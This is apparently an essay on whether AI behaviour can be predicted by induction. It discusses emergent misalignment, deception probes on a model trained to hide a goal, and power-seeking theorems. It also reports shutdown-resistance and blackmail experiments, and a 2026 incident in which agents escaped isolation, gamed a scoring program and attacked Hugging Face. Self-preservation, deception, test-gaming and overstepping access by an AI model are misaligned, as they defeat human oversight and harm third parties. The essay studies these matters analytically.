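Researchers can use probes to look for a common feature inside a model. They can also change the model's behavior in one area and check whether it changes elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 percent of its answers were badly misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

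One comparison in the study is important for induction. When the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, the broad misconduct didn't appear. The code was just as insecure, so the insecurity alone can't explain why the misconduct spread. The two sets of examples differed in whether they suggested a sneaky assistant or a helpful one.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), who cite Goodman on projectibility, looked for the opposite effect in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They took a version of the small model Mistral 7B that would help with anything and trained it on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 examples of good responses to harmful requests. In some training sets, the harmful requests covered many areas. In others, they covered only harassment or only illegal acts, and the researchers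 removed requests that overlapped with certain other areas, such as weapons.

The narrowly trained models did significantly better than the original on a general safety benchmark and on areas the researchers had removed from the training data. But a model's performance on requests like those in its training didn't reliably predict its performance on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had used four different moral outlooks to write the good responses, and the ranking of the outlooks changed between familiar and unfamiliar requests. So the training method that does best on familiar cases may not generalize best.

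### From one model to another

A researcher can't simply move a probe from one language model to another with a different design, because the numbers in their activations don't correspond. She can reuse the method for building the probe, but she has to fit new weights. Such methods have worked fairly consistently on lies that a prompt asks for. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models, the largest of which had about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in their probes' performance on Gemma 2 9B, and 71.0 percent on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

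Language models resemble Millikan's 1969 Valiants in this respect. Companies train them on much of the same text, with similar designs and methods, so it isn't surprising that what works on one often works on another. For the same reason, 31 models provide less evidence than the number suggests. Results from them are also weak evidence about a system with a different history, such as Pluribus, which learned poker mostly by playing against copies of itself.

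A single language model may also be too broad a kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users whom its instructions described as business customers, and to deny having this goal. With other users it behaved normally. Their probe identified the false denials to business customers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The model gave other users the same denial when they asked about the goal, but the probe caught only 2 percent of those denials at a threshold that also flagged 2 percent of honest answers. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for each type of user, and that the persona for non-business users doesn't "believe" that it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questions a model under one persona may learn little about how it behaves under another.

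### Copied culture

Personas could also support predictions from people to models, because models learn from text that people wrote. The closest philosophical account is Godman's. She thinks that bodies of knowledge that people copy from one another keep their open-ended projectibility when their mechanisms change, and that biological kinds do not.

Her main example comes from the anthropologist Linda-Anne Rebhun, who studied a group of illnesses that people recognize in northeastern Brazil. One is *peito aberto*, or open chest. According to local belief, a woman's heart swells with compassion, and the swelling and her suppressed anger push her chest open, letting in harmful influences. A healer measures a string against the patient's forearm and then tries to close it around her chest, but it never closes.

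People pass on this knowledge in conversations and stories, in patients' gestures, and in healers' tools and skills. These have almost nothing physical in common. An anthropologist who has learned from stories which emotions bring on the illness can still expect the same connection to guide a healer's treatment. She can also predict some things that people do not copy from one another. Godman's example is that a visit to a healer gives only temporary relief and that the condition may later get worse.

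Godman argues that copying explains why the content stays stable when the physical form changes. She adapts a three-part model of reproduction in which an existing item serves as a template, some process reproduces its features, and the result is a new item of the same kind. Someone who has learned a custom by watching can pass it on in speech or in writing. Social learning limits what people can learn, but these limits don't require the copy to have the same physical form as the original.

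These predictions are local, however. Learning about Dada helps us predict the behavior of Dadaists and their admirers, but not of people the movement never reached. As with lemurs and primates, we can predict more about people from knowing that they follow Soto Zen than from knowing only that they are Buddhists, because Buddhist traditions have long been changing separately.

Kim could reply, as he could about coins and cigarettes, that the healer and the storyteller are both human. Godman's examples therefore show that content can survive changes in its outward form, but not that it would survive in a completely different kind of copier. Language models are a test of whether it would.

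### Characters learned from human text

Language models appear to meet Godman's conditions. Human writing is the template, and training a model to predict the next word reproduces many of its features. The model also learns how people deceive. CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* using a language model, once dropped out of a game for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The lies about the girlfriend and about GPT-4's eyesight make sense only as human excuses. Someone who knew only how people make excuses could have predicted lies like these, but that knowledge would not have helped her predict how Pluribus bluffs or how a program plays dead.

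Copying human text would justify predictions only about what that text contains. Many people sweat when they lie, or feel guilty afterwards. A model could describe both reactions, but we have no reason to expect it to sweat. What people write about deception also differs from what they do. Fictional villains explain their plans more often than real ones, and most everyday lies never appear in writing. A model might therefore behave more like characters in stories than like the people psychologists study.

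Several researchers have used this idea to explain models' behavior. On the "persona selection model", which Del Pinal and colleagues take from Marks and others (2026), a language model first learns to simulate many characters from human text, and later training brings out and refines one of them. This would explain emergent misalignment. Secretly insecure code fits an untrustworthy character better than an honest one, so training on it brings out an untrustworthy character, which behaves badly in other matters too. This sort of explanation supports many predictions from a little evidence, much as examining one moth's wing supports predictions about other moths.

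Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether narrow training only makes a model more cautious in general. If so, its version of caution shouldn't depend on the moral theory behind the training examples. They wrote four sets of examples. One followed consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and another followed Kantian ethics, which rests on rules that everyone could follow. The other two reflected Aristotle's ethics of character and the idea of an assistant subordinate to humanity. The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse statements such as "I believe in always following a precise set of rules". Even after narrow training, each model tended to express the outlook of its own examples. For example, the consequentialist model agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones.

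This is some evidence that models learn characters, but other explanations remain. Another model had rewritten responses in the training examples to fit the moral theory, so the trained model may have learned the theory's typical phrases rather than a character that holds it. A model can also say that it follows rules without following them. The researchers suggest that an outlook that rarely appears in human text should generalize poorly, since the model would have no existing character to draw on. This prediction is the most worth testing, because it would distinguish copying a familiar character from a general improvement in behavior. A test would train models on equally coherent outlooks that differ in how often people have written about them.

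The experiments with probes also fit the persona account. The Bird Labs model's internal states differed depending on the user, even when it answered the same question in the same words. But the researchers had trained it to behave differently with different users, so this doesn't show that characters arise in models without such training.

Godman's condition of locality applies here too. Later training rewards models for completing tasks, which can teach them behavior that no text describes. Human deception should be a better guide to a model that has learned mostly from text than to one that has since learned at length by trial and error. Copying would still explain the words the second model uses to lie, but perhaps not the situations in which it lies.

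### Anecdotes and loose categories

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticized research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. They compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behavior. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded from video recordings that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues thought studies of scheming had the same faults, and also lacked control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming is.

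Human testers set up the task in the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA and helped to carry it out, so the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked in 2023 how much of it was really GPT-4's doing. People have widely repeated the story as a case of a machine that deceived a person on its own initiative. We also can't learn from a single episode how often such a thing would happen, or which change in the circumstances would have prevented it.

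The objection to loose categories is close to Kim's objection to treating jade as a kind that supports induction. If "scheming" covers a model that follows an instruction to win by any means, a model that repeats a plot from fiction and a model that has acquired a goal of its own, then many examples of the first are little evidence about the third. Using one word for all three will still tempt people to generalize from the first to the third.

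One answer to complaints about definitions had already come from Park and colleagues, who wrote that if AI systems systematically spread false beliefs, debates about what to call this "will provide little comfort". That is right about harm that has already happened, but it doesn't help with prediction, because the same harm can have different causes, and these will have different effects next time.

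Later studies have addressed some of the demands. Cooney and colleagues, who also work at the AI Security Institute, included control questions in their audits. For example, they asked the model that hides its knowledge of the user's gender whether it knew the user's age, to which the honest answer was no. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate lying from obedience, much as a sceptic about Nim would have wanted trials with the teacher's hands out of sight.

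Anecdotes of deception now include cases that no researcher requested. Hollinsworth and colleagues refer to several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped from restricted environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. These incidents are evidence against the suspicion that models deceive only when asked. But we can't infer from them whether a model that misled its operators in one incident would also do so in a task where it had nothing to gain. Researchers could find out by rerunning the same task many times with the incentive removed.

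## Power-seeking as a prediction from goals

Researchers mostly predict deception from earlier cases of deception, but some predict power-seeking from goals alone, much as Shepard derived his curve from the problem that every learner faces. They claim that agents with very different aims will tend to acquire resources and avoid being stopped, because doing so helps with almost any aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012 ("instrumental" means useful as a means to something else). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

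The inference from goals to power-seeking doesn't depend on what the agent is like inside. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a hypothetical visitor to a distant planet who finds giant metal pipes and high-voltage superconducting cables. She would guess that intelligent beings had built the structure for some purpose, even if she knew nothing about them or what the purpose was, because electricity is useful for so many things. If similar reasoning applies to seeking power, we can predict something about Kim's Martians, and about an AI system, without studying their brains or circuits.

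### One outcome or two

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a later choice between B and C. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we treat the values it places on the three outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution, and we assume there are no ties. Each outcome then has a one-in-three chance of being the best. Since the second option gives access to two of the three outcomes, an agent that chooses well will take it two times in three.

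If the second option keeps *n* outcomes open, the best outcome lies behind it with probability

n / (n + 1).

Suppose an agent with randomly chosen goals can either accept outcome A or keep other outcomes open. The probability that it prefers to keep the others open is 90 percent if there are 9 of them and 99 percent if there are 99. If A is being switched off, and staying on keeps 99 other outcomes open, then 99 in 100 such agents will prefer to stay on. They can have this preference without fearing being switched off or valuing power for itself.

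We can drop the assumption about random draws and start from any goal. Suppose an agent values A at 3, B at 1 and C at 0, and so prefers the first option. There are six ways to assign these three values to the three outcomes. A gets the 3 in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four. Whenever A is best, swapping the values of A and B gives an arrangement in which B is best, so at least half of the arrangements must favor the second option. The arrangements in which C is best favor the second option both before and after the swap, so more than half favor it overall.

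### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They represent the world as a finite set of states that the agent moves between, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t times its full value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the greatest total discounted reward.

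They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Someone with money can pursue most goals more easily, for example, and someone in handcuffs can't. In their formula, V*(s) is the greatest total reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* itself:

power of s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

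Suppose that rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever and collects the same reward at every step, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can move between two states, and stay in either, will settle in the better one. The average of the larger of two such draws is 2/3, so its power is 2/3. (This is the same number as the probability in the example with A, B and C only because the rewards are uniform. The probability is two in three whatever distribution the values come from.)

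The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a copy of all the futures available after the second, but with different states. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A companion result shows that, for any particular state, most reward functions give agents that maximize their long-run average reward a reason not to end up there forever. Being switched off is one such state, so these agents will tend to avoid it.

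In the video game *Pac-Man*, moving toward a nearby ghost leads to a "game over" screen, while moving away keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favor moving away, although most of them are unrelated to the game's score. They say the tendency comes from the structure of the environment, and that explaining it doesn't require human-like instincts in the agent.

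The result has limits, most of them stated in the paper. It covers optimal policies in worlds that have a finite number of states and that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything. An agent that cares only about its next step gains nothing from keeping later options open. The action that leads to the most power isn't always best for most goals, because power is an average over goals, and a state that is slightly worse for most goals can have a higher average if it is far better for a few. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

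### Counting outcomes

The number of outcomes that an option keeps open depends on how we divide them up. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this to argue that the danger Turner and colleagues describe would be easy to remove. He replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it can move freely among harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the simple example, if 98 Dreamland states replace A while B and C stay unchanged, the best outcome is in Dreamland 98 times in 100.

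Thorstad says that defenders of the theorem have two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case engineers can protect us by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and treat them as a single outcome. He sympathizes with the second option but thinks it abandons the counting argument.

The second answer seems right, but we can still count outcomes if we count only the differences that the agent cares about. If B and C differ only in the color of a wall, and the agent is indifferent to color, then they count as one outcome and the probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A defender of the prediction can reply that a world in which the agent is still running can turn out in many ways, and that some of the differences will matter under most goals. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about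 the agent's goals, and the prediction was supposed to hold without one.

### Goals that training produces

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, and we learn little about what it will do by counting the rearrangements of that goal that would favor something else. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements in which he is a criminal but does not make him any more likely to be one.

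The formula n/(n + 1) applies only if training leaves the ranking of outcomes to chance. Suppose instead that developers train models to switch off when asked, and 95 in 100 models come to rank that outcome highest. Then 5 in 100 will prefer to stay on, whether staying on keeps 2 outcomes open or 2,000. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

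Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the result to trained systems. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training. Rewards during training depend only on the situations that came up, so many goals fit them equally well, including goals that differ only in whether they favor shutting down or continuing in a new situation. So training does not rule out the goals that favor continuing, and by the counting argument these are the majority.

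This argument has the same structure as Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. We can invent a rival like "grue" for every future date, and the rivals vastly outnumber "green", yet nobody concludes that the next emerald will probably be blue. A learner's expectations depend on how it generalizes, which we can't determine by counting the hypotheses that fit the evidence. By Shepard's reasoning, a model that has accepted shutdown in a thousand situations should tend to accept it in similar ones.

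But a network may not generalize in the way its developers would. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but which learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks capable models trained on text from almost every area of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors for use in research in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but weaker evidence of how it would act.

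*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that training itself may strengthen power-seeking, because gaining resources or influence often leads to results that developers reward. If developers penalize power-seeking whenever they notice it, the model may learn to do it discreetly. The paper also reports a 2023 experiment in which language models trained to maximize their game scores took the most power-seeking actions. The training explanation is a better basis for prediction than counting goals, because it identifies a cause that acts on the goals a model actually acquires. It resembles Papineau's explanation of why different species avoid injury.

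Turner himself is cautious here. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, and it is still unknown whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

### What else a power-seeker will do

Even if most goals favored keeping options open, we would still need to know what else to expect of an agent that does so. If we define power as the ability to achieve goals, we learn nothing from predicting that an agent with more power will achieve them better. The prediction that it will avoid being switched off goes beyond the definition. Turner and colleagues also expect optimal agents to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they call this a conjecture and say they don't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

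In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are picked at random. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and another toward keeping one's present desires. Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the second in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some bias toward keeping options open, but doubts that it would lead an agent to disempower humanity. Disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer independent agents to interact with.

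Like eyes, power-seekers seem to support a few predictions, each of which needs its own reason. The link between keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is informative, so a critic could not use Shapiro's dilemma about corkscrews to show that "power-seeking" has no laws beyond its definition. But a model that avoids shutdown in one test may not try to acquire money or computers in another, and finding out whether it would requires something like the transfer studies on deception.

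Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorem mostly supports the first claim, but warnings about catastrophe depend on the third.

He illustrates the point with money, which Turner and colleagues also use as their everyday example of power. People with very different aims want money, as the thesis predicts. But few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Fewer still want to rule the world. So the fact that people generally want money is a poor guide to how far someone will go to get it.

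People also want money for different reasons, and those reasons affect how we should expect them to behave. Suppose two women each take a second job, one because she needs $8,000 for her daughter's operation and the other because she enjoys being richer than her neighbors. For a few months they may behave in the same way. Once they have $8,000, we should expect the first to cut back her hours and the second to carry on. If someone offered the operation for free, only the first would quit. We couldn't predict these differences if we knew only that both women were "money-seeking." The theorem also doesn't include the second woman's motive, rivalry, so observing her tells us little about an agent that wants resources only as a means.

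*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains an important kernel of truth, and that it is more likely to predict the behavior of AI agents if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Hardly anyone has had such an opportunity, so the fact that most people don't seize power is weak evidence about what people would do if they could. Thorstad would reply that most people don't want power anyway. The disagreement is partly about whether human restraint comes from decency or from a lack of opportunity, and whether training gives AI systems the equivalent of decency.

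### Models that avoid being switched off

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, tested whether language models would let someone turn them off. The models solved simple math problems, and partway through they received a warning that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's model o3 disabled the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the mechanism in 7 of 100.

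The result looks like an instance of Russell's remark about coffee, since a model can't finish its problems once the computer is off. But there are at least two explanations. The model might place a high value on continuing to run, or it might have received two conflicting instructions and followed the one about finishing the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this by telling the models explicitly that complying with a shutdown took priority over completing the task, and the resistance disappeared. If the models had valued staying on for its own sake, clearer wording should have made less difference. In a later paper, the Palisade researchers reported that some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism even when clearly told not to, so ambiguity may not explain every case.

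An Anthropic study from the same year, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested whether models would use leverage over people. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies email access at fictional firms. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. In another version, researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded it was in a test.

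Critics object that such scenarios are contrived, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few alternatives. They also said they had seen no such behavior in real use. In terms of the simple example, the designers chose A, B and C in advance. So the 96 percent figure is a good prediction for other runs of the same scenario but a poor one for an office assistant that can ask its manager to reconsider. The difference between 55.1 and 6.5 percent suggests that the figure also depends on what the model believes about its situation, though a model's statements about this may be unreliable.

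### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, language models that work through many steps by themselves and can use a computer, on a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called the episode "a canonical event for frontier AI". Because the agents gained access to another company's systems, it is natural to call this power-seeking and to expect them to take over whatever they can reach.

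Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why the agents did it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety organization. They analyzed about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, they had another model list the reasons that appeared in the records, and an agent could have several.

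| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score the agent's task, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
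| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same model classified about 60 percent of the agents as mainly wanting to understand the scoring program, and roughly 30 percent as mainly wanting solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. They also say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, but this matters less here because both concern the test.

Many of the agents had received tasks that nobody could complete as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They expected the scoring program to read their records and disqualify cheats, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check. An observer who knew the agents' goal and their mistaken expectation could have predicted their interest in the scoring program. Classifying the agents as "power-seeking" would not have led to that prediction.

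One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems would turn out to be connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest. The woman who stopped working once her daughter had the operation behaved the same way.

A defender of instrumental convergence can fairly say that the thesis describes this behavior. The agents had a modest goal, passing a test, and broke into a company to achieve it. Many joined without a clear plan, hoping to find something useful, which resembles keeping options open. But the thesis is about agents with very different goals, and these agents all had much the same one. About 95 percent of them were also copies of a single research model. Seven hundred of them therefore provide little evidence about how agents with other goals would behave.

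The thesis's prediction that agents avoid being stopped did worse. Several agents agreed to risky experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents. One with a large budget left hesitated but went ahead, reasoning that its own chances might already be "near zero". Turner and colleagues' theorem allows for this. An agent loses nothing by stopping if every outcome it can still reach is just as bad, and stopping may be its best outcome if it also values the success of others. But anyone who had labeled these agents power-seekers and predicted that they would all try to keep running would have been wrong.

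The incident also weakens Thorstad's argument from models' moral understanding. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that this rarely changed what the agents did. Exceptions included one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. The agents could evidently recognize a moral reason, as GPT-4o did in Thorstad's conversation, but most of them didn't act on it.

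If we knew only that agents broke into a company's systems, at least three causes could explain the break-in, and each would lead to different predictions.

| Main cause | If the agents' tasks had been solvable | If the company's systems proved useless for the test | If an agent had been working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to pass the test | Far fewer attacks | The agents stop | It might still attack |
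| Wanting access to systems in general | Attacks continue | The agents carry on | It attacks if it can |
| Going along with other agents | Attacks depend on whether others start one | The agents carry on while others do | No attack |

The finding about motive favors the first row for most of the agents. The third row seems to apply to some as well, given the numbers for assignments and for helping others, and Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If the classifications are right, the second row was the main cause for at most about one agent in ten.

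The best precautions also differ by row. If most agents wanted to pass the test, OpenAI could prevent many such attacks by removing impossible tasks and explaining how it scores the rest. If they wanted access in general, neither change would help much, and the company would have to rely on stronger barriers. If they were following one another, cutting off communication would help most. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So their finding is a reasonable guide to how copies of this model would behave on another impossible test, but a much weaker guide to how a different model would behave with a different goal.
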